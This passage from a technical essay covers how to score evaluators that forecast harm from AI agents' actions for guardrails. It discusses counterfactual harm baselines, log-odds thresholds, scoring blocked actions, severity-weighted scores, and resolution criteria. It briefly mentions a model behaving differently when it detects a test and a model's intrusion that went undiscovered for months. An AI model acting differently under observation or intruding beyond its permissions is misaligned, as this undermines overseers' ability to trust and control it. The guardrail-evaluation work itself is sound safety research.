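An evaluator's probability of counterfactual harm therefore cannot be scored against ordinary labels, but separate estimates of the risk with and without the action can. Someone decides at random whether the agent acts, then scores the 10% forecast on the cases in which it acted and the 8% forecast on those in which it did not. In software, an engineer can partly get around the problem by copying a machine, running the action on only one of the two, and comparing them. The engineer can check this way whether the action deleted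 a file, but not how the deletion affected the customer who needed it.

### The dispute over using these quantities

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that trial and observational data together can show more about how individuals respond than either can alone. This information can help people decide whether to look for a way to identify those an action would save. The search is worthwhile if the action harms 100 people in 1,000 and saves 80, but not if it harms 20 and saves nobody, even though the net harm is the same.

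Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. No rule based on the same information produces more recoveries than treating everyone. The treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 21% of patients, but withholding it for that reason means 28 fewer recoveries per 100 patients. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment they didn't receive, unless the world is fully deterministic.

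The decision to treat can depend on whether harming one person is worse than failing to save another. If the two count equally, the unknown share cancels out, because benefits minus harms is always 28 per 100. If a harm counts three times as much as a benefit, the net value is 28 − 2h, where h is now the number harmed per 100. That value could be anywhere from 28 to −14, so the doctor cannot determine from the trial whether to treat. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that policies based on such unequal weights will generally lead to more deaths. They add that nobody could check from direct observations whether such a policy had worked, because patients never learn whether they were among those harmed.

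Their alternative, interventionist harm, means giving a patient a treatment whose expected result, given what is known about the patient, is worse than that of no treatment. A trial can establish whether a treatment is harmful in this sense. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply to an objection from Mueller and Pearl. They argue that the two kinds of analysis always give the same answer about when there is harm, and that people on both sides will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

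Richens and colleagues are willing to give up some benefit to avoid harm. Their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, predicts that a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the assumption that a patient's random factors stay the same at every dose, an assumption no trial can test.

People who set a guardrail's threshold may reasonably weigh harms more heavily than benefits. For scoring, the interventionist side has a much stronger case, because a Brier score requires an observable outcome.

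### The rise in log-odds over withholding an answer

Bengio and colleagues use a baseline of doing nothing, since their guardrail limits how far an answer may raise the log-odds of harm over withholding it. If the probability of harm is p₁ with the answer and p₀ without it, the rise is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

with any fall counted as zero. If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds go from −4.60 to −3.89, a rise of about 0.70.

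The measure requires only the two risks, so it avoids the problem of the unknown share. But harms and rescues cancel out, so the measure would show no rise for an answer that hurt 80 people and saved 80 others.

Log-odds also weight rare and common harms very differently than a simple difference in probability does. A rise from 50% to 67% also raises the log-odds by about 0.70, although it means 17 extra harms per 100 cases instead of one. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million and release one that raised it from 50% to 62%. Being strict about tiny risks makes sense for a catastrophe, but the rule seems too lenient for an everyday harm that is already common.

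Bengio and colleagues state that the measure assumes withholding an answer is the safe option. If someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous together and gets no answer, they may take both. Where not answering carries risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a cautious default action.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose the system gives 20 answers, and each raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 compared with withholding only that answer. Each increase is below a threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a second measure, which compares the whole series of answers with a system that never answers. They do not specify how to divide the total allowed increase among individual answers.

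In their earlier paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues took no position on the baseline and allowed for both Richens's and Beckers's definitions.

### Actions that the guardrail blocked

When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done. Suppose an evaluator gives 900 of an agent's actions a 1% chance of causing harm and the other 100 a 40% chance, and the guardrail blocks the 100. Nine of the 900 cause harm. Dropping the blocked actions and scoring the rest is the simplest response, but it hides every false alarm that led to a block. The evaluator looks perfectly calibrated on the remaining 900, and its score would be the same whether 40 of the blocked actions were dangerous or none were. The base rate of harm for all 1,000 actions could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

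Assigning the same outcome to every blocked action is no better. Recording them all as harmless favors an evaluator that rated each at 0%, and recording them all as harmful favors one that rated each at 100%.

Running a random share of the blocked actions in a sealed test environment gives real outcomes. If engineers run 50 of the 100 and 20 cause harm, the estimated rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. That interval is wide, but it rules out a harm rate near zero. Because half the blocked actions were run, each one run counts twice in the overall score. The choice has to be random, since engineers who pick the actions that look safest to run will underestimate the harm. The method fails where the harm depends on people outside the test, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

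Experts can also estimate what would have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, tested this on 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Hospital records showed whether 1,068 of them recovered. The records did not show this for the other 1,429 because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support (867) or because organ failure or another arrest had intervened (562). Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 patients and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

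Dropping the 1,429 patients with unknown outcomes would be badly misleading, because they were much sicker than the rest, and two thirds of them were in the deepest category of coma. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered. Without assumptions about the others, the recovery rate for all 2,497 patients could be anything from 29% to 86%.

Shen and colleagues trained some models on the known outcomes alone and others on the experts' estimates as well. They measured how well each model ranked patients by its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of recovery to a patient who recovered than to one who did not.

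| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models rank patients almost equally well but give very different probabilities. The model trained only on known outcomes gives the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts do. But on patients with known outcomes, both models that learned from the experts have worse Brier scores than the 0.218 that would come from giving every patient a 68% chance of recovery. One likely reason is that the models had only a few early measurements. A model must give two patients with the same measurements the same probability, even if doctors at the bedside had good reason to continue treatment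 for only one of them.

Nobody can tell whether the experts were right. They may also share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment, in which case agreement with the experts would be weak evidence. Shen and colleagues therefore report the two groups of patients separately and don't treat the experts' estimates as outcomes.

The same separation makes sense for an AI guardrail, which also has an advantage over the hospital. Engineers can ask experts to judge the blocked actions in the random sample before running them, then compare the judgments with the results. If the experts' judgments are accurate, their estimates deserve some trust for similar actions that are too dangerous to run.

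## Choosing between yes-or-no, graded and severity-weighted outcomes

When a resolver finds that an action left someone worse off than in the baseline, the resolver may also need to record how much worse. The resolver can enter a 1 for any harm regardless of severity, a grade from mild to fatal, or an amount such as dollars lost. This choice determines which formulas can score the evaluator, and one natural formula rewards exaggeration.

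### Yes or no

A yes-or-no outcome is the easiest to record, and it lets an investigator check an evaluator quickly. Each case adds between 0 and 1 to the total Brier score, so no single case can shift an average over 1,000 cases by more than 0.001. The US intelligence community used such outcomes in the forecasting tournaments it sponsored in the early 2010s. The organizers chose questions that would resolve soon and had an estimated 10% to 90% chance of a yes, to give forecasters rapid feedback. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that their winning program had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors' on more than 400 questions.

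Yes-or-no outcomes also suit a guardrail, which either blocks an action or lets it through. If blocking costs B and the harm costs L, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm, p, is above B/L. But B/L is a single number only if all harms are about equally bad. If blocking causes a delay that costs $50, the threshold is 10% for a $500 harm and 1 in 100,000 for a $5 million harm.

The Brier score also ignores the severity of harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten cause a bruise and one causes a death. One evaluator assigns a 90% probability of harm to each action that causes a bruise and 1% to the one that causes the death. Another assigns 1% to each bruise-causing action and 90% to the fatal one. Both assign 0% to every harmless action. Their Brier scores are 0.0011 and 0.0098 (lower is better), so the evaluator that missed the death looks nine times better. Counting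 only deaths as harm would reverse the ranking, but the comparison would then depend on a single event.

### Graded severity

A graded scale records both the bruises and the death but gives them different grades. A good model is the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a scale from the US National Cancer Institute that cancer researchers use to record side effects. The last column below adds invented counterparts for an office agent.

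| Grade | Effect on the patient | Counterpart for an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild or no symptoms, no treatment needed | An error that staff can ignore |
| 2 | Moderate, needs minor treatment or limits daily tasks | An error that takes an hour to fix |
| 3 | Severe, needs a hospital stay or limits self-care | An outage that requires restoring a backup |
| 4 | Life-threatening, needs urgent treatment | Loss of data that the business cannot run without |
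| 5 | Death | Permanent closure of the business |

The scale bases its grades on what the patient needs or can no longer do, with separate criteria for hundreds of side effects. If a grade were labelled only "severe", each doctor would have to decide what that meant. Labellers also tend to agree less as grades get finer.

With a graded outcome, the evaluator states a probability for every grade, and the ranked probability score (RPS), which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, scores the whole set. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, describe it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. Take a simple scale of none, minor, serious and fatal. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the stated probabilities that the harm is at least minor, at least serious, and fatal, and let H₁, H₂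 and H₃ be 1 or 0 according to whether it was. Then

RPS = [(P₁ − H₁)² + (P₂ − H₂)² + (P₃ − H₃)²]/3.

Each term in the RPS is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about one severity threshold. With only two grades, there is only one term, so the RPS equals the Brier score. Here are two forecasts for an action that killed someone.

| | None | Minor | Serious | Fatal | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
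| Evaluator A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Evaluator B | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 0.29 |

Evaluator A gave a 30% chance of at least minor harm, 20% of at least serious harm and 10% of death, so its ranked probability score (RPS) is (0.7² + 0.8² + 0.9²)/3. The logarithmic score is 2.30 for both evaluators because each gave death a 10% chance. The RPS favors evaluator B because it thought at least serious harm was likely.

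The RPS is strictly proper because each term is a Brier score, so the evaluator gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability of reaching each threshold. Together, those probabilities determine the probability of each grade.

The RPS can be computed without specifying how much worse death is than a serious injury. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) recommends it when people can rank outcomes but cannot quantify the differences between them. But averaging the terms gives every step equal weight, so going from no harm to a bruise counts as much as going from a serious injury to death. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) points out that this treats the grades as evenly spaced.

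Common harms also dominate the total. Suppose 10% of actions cause at least minor harm, 1% at least serious harm and 0.01% a death. An evaluator that always states these base rates has expected terms of 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001. The term for deaths is about a thousandth of the total, so an evaluator could fail to predict them with almost no effect on its score.

### Expected loss

If the record holds an amount, the evaluator can state an expected loss m instead of a set of probabilities. When the loss L is known, the score is (m − L)². Writing μ for the true mean of L, the expected score is

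(m − μ)² + Var(L),

where Var(L), the variance of the loss, does not depend on the forecast. The best report is therefore the true mean. If L can only be 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of harm and the formula is the Brier score again.

As with probabilities, scoring by the plain gap |m − L| would reward an evaluator for forecasting no harm from nearly every action. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that this score rewards forecasting the median loss, which is zero for any action with less than a 50% chance of causing a loss.

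Expected loss is the natural input for a guardrail that weighs losses against benefits. But it doesn't distinguish a certain loss of $1,000 from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million, because both have the same mean. A small company would survive losing $1,000 but might not survive losing $10 million.

### Weighting each case by its realized severity

Severity can be added to a yes-or-no forecast by multiplying each case's score by how bad the outcome was, but this rewards forecasters for reporting a higher probability of harm than they believe. It does so because it penalizes a missed harm far more than a false alarm, even though that difference seems right.

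Suppose the scorer gives harmful cases a weight of 100 and harmless ones a weight of 1. For a true probability q and a stated probability p, the expected penalty is

100q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

−200q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 0,

p = 100q/(100q + 1 − q).

Because the weight multiplies the odds of harm by 100, the best report for q = 1% is 1/1.99, or about 50%. An honest evaluator that states 1% has an expected penalty of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for one that states 50%.

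| True probability | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |

A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would end up blocking every action with a true risk above 0.11%.

This problem arises with any proper score, not just the Brier score. Lerch and colleagues explain that weighting the score by the outcome rewards a forecaster who multiplies each outcome's true probability by its weight and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of no harm, a 0.9% chance of minor harm and a 0.1% chance of death, and the weights are 1, 10 and 1,000. The products are 0.99, 0.09 and 1, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 48% chance of death.

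A developer who trains a model on a yes-or-no score that gives harms a fixed weight of 100 can undo the distortion by dividing the model's odds of harm by 100. This doesn't help when comparing evaluators, because those who reported their true probabilities have already scored worse than those who inflated them. The correction also fails if each harm is weighted by its actual damage, which varies and isn't known in advance.

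Weights that depend only on what is known before the action do not change which probability is best to report. If the scorer decides beforehand that payments count ten times as much as filing, the expected score for a payment is multiplied by ten whatever probability is reported, so the best report is still the true probability.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Looking only at disasters is an extreme version of the same mistake, since it gives every harmless case a weight of zero. Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Their examples include the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, after a trial over the lack of a warning, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted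 the scientists in 2015.

A company that reviews its evaluators only after an agent has done damage cannot tell from those incidents which evaluator is better, however many it records. An evaluator that gives every action a 90% chance of harm has a Brier score of 0.01 on the incidents, which is close to perfect. If 10 of 1,000 actions cause harm, its score on all 1,000 is 0.80, which is very poor.

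The bias comes from selecting cases by their outcome, so selecting them by the forecast is safe. An investigator can take every action that an evaluator rated above 50% and count how many caused harm, because an honest evaluator should pass that check.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with a simulation in which each observation is a signal plus random noise. The first forecaster knows the signal and makes the perfect forecast given that knowledge. The second knows only the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", shifts the first forecaster's forecast upward by 2.5. The scores below use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a version of the RPS for amounts, which adds up the Brier scores at every threshold. Lower scores are better.

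| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS, all cases, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores far worse than the other two forecasters over all cases, but best when only the highest outcomes count. If outcomes are predictable enough, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases, but rare harms from AI agents are unlikely to be that predictable.

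### Fixing weights on thresholds in advance

The last column of the table shows the repair, which puts the weights on severity thresholds instead of on outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, developed it for the CRPS. On a graded scale, the weighted score is

w₁(P₁ − H₁)² + w₂(P₂ − H₂)² + w₃(P₃ − H₃)²,

with weights that the scorer fixes before seeing any outcomes. Every case counts at every threshold, including the cases in which nothing happened. A weight of 100 on death multiplies the penalty for missing a death by 100, and it multiplies the penalty for a false alarm about death by 100 as well. If the true probability of death is 1%, that term is

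100 × [0.01(1 − P₃)² + 0.99P₃²],

which is smallest at P₃ = 1%.

The scorer can choose weights large enough for deaths to affect the total score noticeably. In the earlier example with terms of 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, a weight of about 900 on the death threshold would make it contribute as much as the threshold for minor harm. But a single death could then add as much as 900 to the total score, so the ranking of evaluators could depend on one or two cases.

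Severity weights reflect what the scorer cares about, but they don't make up for missing evidence. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests between a correct forecast and a wrong one, with only about five observations expected in the tail, the range of extreme outcomes. At the more extreme thresholds, one-sided tests that used the ordinary logarithmic score on all the data detected the difference much more often than tests that used tail-weighted scores. When two forecasts differ across the whole range of outcomes, ignoring the ordinary cases discards useful evidence. Weighted scores are more useful when evaluators do well on ordinary cases for reasons that have little to do with disasters.

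Emphasizing extremes during training can also worsen forecasts of common outcomes. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained three kinds of model to forecast wind speeds in the UK. None gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds under standard training, and making the models more flexible did not solve the problem. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated extremes improved those forecasts but worsened forecasts of common wind speeds.

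### A rare loss that supplies most of the total

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. A hundred of them cost $1,000 each, and every action also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The small losses add up to $100,000. On average, 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 large loss occurs, so the expected cost of large losses is $10 million. Large losses therefore account for 99% of the expected total of $10.1 million, yet the chance that none occurs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

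Two hypothetical evaluators each use one forecast for every action. One forecasts the true average expected loss, $1,010, and the other ignores the rare event and forecasts $10. Their average squared errors, in squared dollars, are as follows.

| | No large loss (37% chance) | One large loss (37% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $1,010 | 1,009,900 | About 10 billion |
| Forecast of $10 | 9,900 | About 10 billion |

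If no large loss occurs, the evaluator that ignored that possibility scores about a hundred times better. If one occurs, the accurate evaluator scores better, but only by about one part in 10,000, because the error on that single action makes up nearly all of both scores. Its lead is larger in the remaining 26% of cases, where two or more large losses occur. The accurate forecast scores better on average over all possible histories, so squared error is still proper, but the company sees only one history.

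A yes-or-no record hides the problem because it gives every loss the same weight. If any loss counts as harm, the expected number of harms is about 101, and the large loss is only one of them. An evaluator who predicts the hundred small losses perfectly but never warns about the large one will still have a Brier score of about 0.0001 if the large loss occurs.

### The argument over yes-or-no forecasts and payoffs

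Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong tool for losses of this kind. He compares them to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. He points out that people often estimate the expected loss from a disaster by multiplying the probability of passing some threshold K by K, which ignores how far the loss may exceed K.

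The size of the mistake depends on the tail of the distribution. For a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, losses that pass a high threshold rarely go much beyond it, and the error becomes negligible as K rises. For a fat-tailed one, the error does not shrink. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the true expected loss from cases above K is

K × P(L > K) × α/(α − 1),

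provided α, the tail index, is above 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million. Multiplying gives $10,000. The true figure is $15,000 if α = 3, and $72,500 if α = 1.16, the value that Taleb associates with the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land. Two evaluators could give the same correct probability for the yes-or-no question while the actions they judged differed almost fivefold in expected loss.

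Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. In one of Taleb's examples, an amount keeps the same mean while its spread grows. The chance that it exceeds that mean falls toward zero, but the expected payoff from the cases that exceed it rises. An evaluator could therefore be correct to lower its probability of harm while the situation becomes more dangerous.

Tetlock and colleagues, whose tournaments Taleb had criticized, reply that they wanted to improve analysts' answers to questions that resolve soon, some of which may give early warning of larger disasters, and never meant to estimate the size of extreme losses. They agree that estimating tail risk requires different scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, and forecasts of the full range of outcomes. They also agree that nobody knows how well their methods work for very rare events. But they argue that Taleb's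 side also depends on probability judgments, because someone who wants precautions against catastrophic risks, but not against every frightening story, must judge which stories are too improbable to act on.

In a counter-reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues insist that being good at predicting the probability of passing a threshold provides no information about the expected loss beyond it. They also doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Their own formula suggests a less drastic conclusion. It splits the expected loss from cases above K into two parts:

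K × P(L > K) + ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from K upward.

The second part consists entirely of probabilities of passing higher thresholds, so one yes-or-no forecast is not enough to determine the expected loss, but forecasts at many thresholds would be. Taleb's earlier paper raises a similar point as an objection, since matching an open-ended loss exactly would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, but a guardrail needs only a good approximation.

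For some risks even the expected loss is not well defined. Taleb and colleagues estimate that the tail index (α) of pandemics and wars is below 1, which makes the mean infinite. Real losses have a cap, such as the world's population or the total value of its assets, but the expected loss then depends on the cap. With α = 1 and a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million, the expected loss from cases above $1 million is about $79,000 if losses are capped at $1 billion and $148,000 if they are capped at $1 trillion. Anyone who scores expected losses should fix the cap in advance.

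### What no proper score can detect

Even when forecasts cover the whole distribution, no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a forecast with the correct tail from one with the wrong tail, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For any true distribution, if the allowed forecasts include one with a heavier tail, then for any margin, however small, some forecast with a much heavier tail has an expected score within that margin of the best possible.

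The proof uses the forecast λF + (1 − λ)G, where G is the true distribution, F is a distribution with a heavier tail, and λ is a tiny fraction such as one in a billion. As λ shrinks, the forecast's expected score approaches that of G. But for every λ above zero, the forecast has the heavy tail of F, because far enough out, F's contribution outweighs G's. Two evaluators could therefore have nearly identical scores even if one's forecast implies a finite expected loss and the other's implies an infinite one.

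The theorem still applies if evaluators weight the tail more heavily or use several scores at once, as Allen, Koh and colleagues showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024). They recommend checking calibration in the tail directly, in two steps. The first compares how often losses exceed a high threshold with how often the evaluator predicted they would. The second checks whether the losses that exceeded it were as large as predicted.

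Suppose an evaluator's forecasts imply 50 losses above $10,000, and 48 occur. Its forecasts of occurrence look fine. If its size forecasts are also accurate, about 12 of the 48 should fall in the top quarter of the size distribution it predicted for such losses. If 30 do, the evaluator badly underestimates how large these losses get. Both checks are necessary because an evaluator can be right about how often large losses occur and wrong about their size, or the reverse. Both also require observed losses above the threshold.

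Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that their theorem has limited practical consequences. It concerns the extreme limit of the tail, such as how fast the probabilities eventually shrink. Users often want something less extreme, such as the loss that an action has a 1% chance of exceeding, or the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Scoring rules can assess the first by itself and the second together with the first. A scale with a fixed top grade also avoids the theorem, because it makes no distinctions beyond that grade.

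The difference in score may still be too small to notice. If the true chance of reaching the top grade is 1 in 10,000, stating 0% worsens an evaluator's expected Brier score at that threshold by only 0.00000001. The logarithmic score would reveal the error only if such a harm occurred.

### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

All of these methods assume that the harms are comparable, but an evaluator for a general-purpose agent has to deal with injuries, financial losses and violations of rights, such as a wrongful arrest or the exposure of medical records.

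Converting everything to money is the most convenient solution, and governments already do it for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023. A definition of harm with thresholds for both deaths and damage can also imply a value per life that nobody chose deliberately. The thresholds in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage, which imply $2 billion per life if the two are equally bad. The study of 272 experts used a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per life. Neither group necessarily meant its two thresholds to be equivalent, but a yes-or-no outcome counts them as the same.

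Violations of rights are harder to price, because a price for a wrongful arrest would imply that enough profit could justify one, which many people reject. A graded scale doesn't need a price. A panel can place a month in hospital, the loss of a year's income and a wrongful week in jail in the same grade. The panel still has to judge these harms equally serious, though a law on reporting AI incidents may already classify some of them. The panel must also decide how to count victims. If an agent takes $100 from each of 1,000 people, that may be a thousand grade 1 harms or one grade 3 harm, depending on whether the scale applies to each person or to the action as a whole.

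Keeping separate records for death and injury, for money and for rights avoids having to weigh these harms against each other during scoring. The evaluator states a probability for each, and whoever runs the guardrail decides how much each matters. Tetlock and colleagues favor a similar division of labor, in which analysts make forecasts and policymakers decide when to raise the alarm. People who disagree about the value of privacy can still agree on whether the evaluator predicted the leaks. However, each record contains fewer events, so it takes longer to find out how well the evaluator predicts harm. Separate records seem worth that delay at least for deaths and rights, whose weight relative to other harms is most disputed.

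### Asking about several thresholds

A practical compromise is to ask for the probability that the harm will exceed each of a few thresholds. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and together they give a rough picture of severity. Here is an invented forecast for one action, with a separate limit for each row.

| Loss of at least | Stated probability | Guardrail blocks above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | 50% |
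| $1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The guardrail would block this action because of the last row alone. The scorer takes a weighted sum of the four rows' Brier scores, with the weights fixed in advance. Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known, because the probability of a loss at or above a threshold can't rise as the threshold rises. For example, if an evaluator gives 1% to a loss of at least $1,000 and 2% to a loss of at least $100,000, its estimates are inconsistent.

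The same answers put limits on the expected loss, which equals the area under the curve of P(L > x). Between two neighboring thresholds, the curve must lie between the two stated probabilities. Multiplying each gap between thresholds by the lower probability and summing the results gives a minimum of about $1,100. Using the higher probability, and assuming that no loss can exceed $100 million, gives a maximum of about $20,900. Adding a threshold at $1 million, with a stated probability of 0.03%, narrows the range to between $1,300 and $14,600. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns losses above $10 million, so another threshold there would help more than one at $10,000.

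The evaluator has to be able to express very small probabilities. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested a commercial model called Jev that reads police reports of road crashes and gives a probability for each of a list of facts. Jev gives only two decimal places, and several of the facts had base rates below that limit, so some calibration error was unavoidable. In the last row of the table, where a $10 million loss has a true probability of 0.01%, an evaluator with the same restriction would have to state either 0% or 1%. The expected cost would then be either $0 or $100,000, instead of the correct $1,000.

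The scorer should also publish the result for each threshold separately. In the example of 10,000 actions, about 101 losses would pass the $1,000 threshold, but probably one or none would pass the $10 million threshold. A good total score could therefore come entirely from the estimates for small losses. A record of 10,000 actions without a $10 million loss would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 3 in 10,000 per action. It would take about 300,000 actions without such a loss to confirm from the record alone that the risk is below the guardrail's limit of 0.001%.

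## Writing resolution criteria for a harm event

Even a numeric threshold such as "a loss of at least $1,000" leaves open whose loss counts, how soon it must follow the action and whose figures the resolver should use. The resolution criteria have to specify these points in writing before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise the resolver will decide them afterward, knowing what happened and perhaps who predicted it.

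### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check a definition with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, and the definition passes if she could tell whether the event happened without asking what the question meant.

"The agent causes serious harm" is too vague to be a resolution criterion, because the person resolving the question would have to ask which agent, harm to whom, how serious and by when. "The office agent sends an email to an address outside the company before 1 April 2027" is nearly precise enough. The resolver would only need to know the time zone and whether a bounced message counts as sent.

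Causal claims are harder, because the clairvoyant may not know what would have happened otherwise. The writer can avoid this problem by naming evidence that will exist, such as a log entry showing that the agent's command deleted a customer's data.

In another respect, the test is too easy, because real resolvers are not clairvoyant. "An employee misuses information that the agent gave him" may be clear to someone who can see what the employee does at home. The writer therefore also needs to check whether an ordinary person with the named evidence could reach the answer by the deadline.

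### The parts of a criterion

A full criterion has nine parts. The table shows each part for an agent that can use a company's files, email and bank account, with one forecast for each task staff assign to it.

| Part | What "the agent causes serious harm" leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Whether programs that the agent starts count | The company's office agent, in any version, and every program it starts |
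| Kind of harm | Injury, lost money, leaked data or all of them | A loss of money to the company or a customer |
| Threshold | How much, and whether small losses add up | At least $10,000 in total from one task |
| Time window | When the agent must act and when the loss must appear | Action from January to March 2027, loss by 30 April, evidence on file by 31 July |
| Causal link | Whether contributing to a loss is enough | The log shows that the agent issued the command that moved the money or destroyed the data |
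| Source of evidence | Whose figures to use | The agent's log, bank statements and repair invoices |
| Resolver | Who decides | An outside accountant who has not seen the forecasts |
| Edge cases | What to do about refunds and approvals | Money recovered later still counts as lost, and so does a payment that an employee approved |
| Rule for voiding | What to do without evidence | Nobody scores a task whose log is missing |

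Suppose the agent pays a forged $12,000 invoice on 20 March and the bank recovers $5,000 in June. The task counts as harm because the criterion ignores later recoveries. Without that clause, one resolver could record a loss of $12,000 and another a loss of $7,000, which is below the threshold.

A clear criterion can still misclassify an event. Suppose the agent passes on a fraudster's bank details and an employee then makes the payment. The agent's command did not move the money, so the task resolves as harmless, although most people would blame the agent at least in part. Requiring only that the agent "materially contributed to the loss" would catch this case, but the accountant would have to judge what is material. For scoring, the rule that is easier to apply usually seems better, provided someone has tested it on past cases to see how often it misclassifies them.

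The time window needs separate dates for the action, the loss and the evidence, because a loss can happen long after the action that caused it and be discovered later still. Anthropic, for example, did not discover its model's January intrusion until August. With a single deadline of 31 March, it would be unclear whether to count a loss that happened in March but was discovered in May. A later deadline for evidence allows more harms to be counted but delays scoring.

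Voiding tasks biases the measured harm rate unless harmful and harmless tasks are equally likely to be void. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks cause harm. The log is missing for half of the harmful tasks, perhaps because the failure also damaged the log, and for 5% of the harmless ones. Voiding the tasks without logs leaves 50 harmful tasks out of 905, a rate of 5.5%, so an evaluator that correctly gave every task 10% would seem to overstate the risk almost twofold. Counting those tasks as harmless gives a rate of 5%, and counting them as harmful gives 14.5%. It would be better to name a second source, such as the bank statements, and void a task only if both are missing.

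No list of edge cases is complete, so the criteria also need a default for cases that nobody foresaw. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents in a public catalog and finds that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous. Psychological harm that builds up over months of conversations with a chatbot, for example, has no obvious date. One option is to resolve all unforeseen cases as harmless. Another is to state the purpose of the criterion and let the resolver follow it, which gives more sensible but less predictable answers.

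### Disputes on a prediction market

Prediction markets can show which criteria cause problems, because people with money at stake read the rules closely. On Polymarket, one of the largest, each market has a question and a description that gives the resolution rules. When the market ends, someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found challenges to 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 markets whose dispute history they could see.

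Even simple questions draw disputes. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise or fall within 15 minutes had a dispute rate of 0.40%, slightly above the average. The rate varies widely with the source used to decide the answer.

| Source that decides the answer | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
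| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Only the market's own description | 126,708 | 0.66% |
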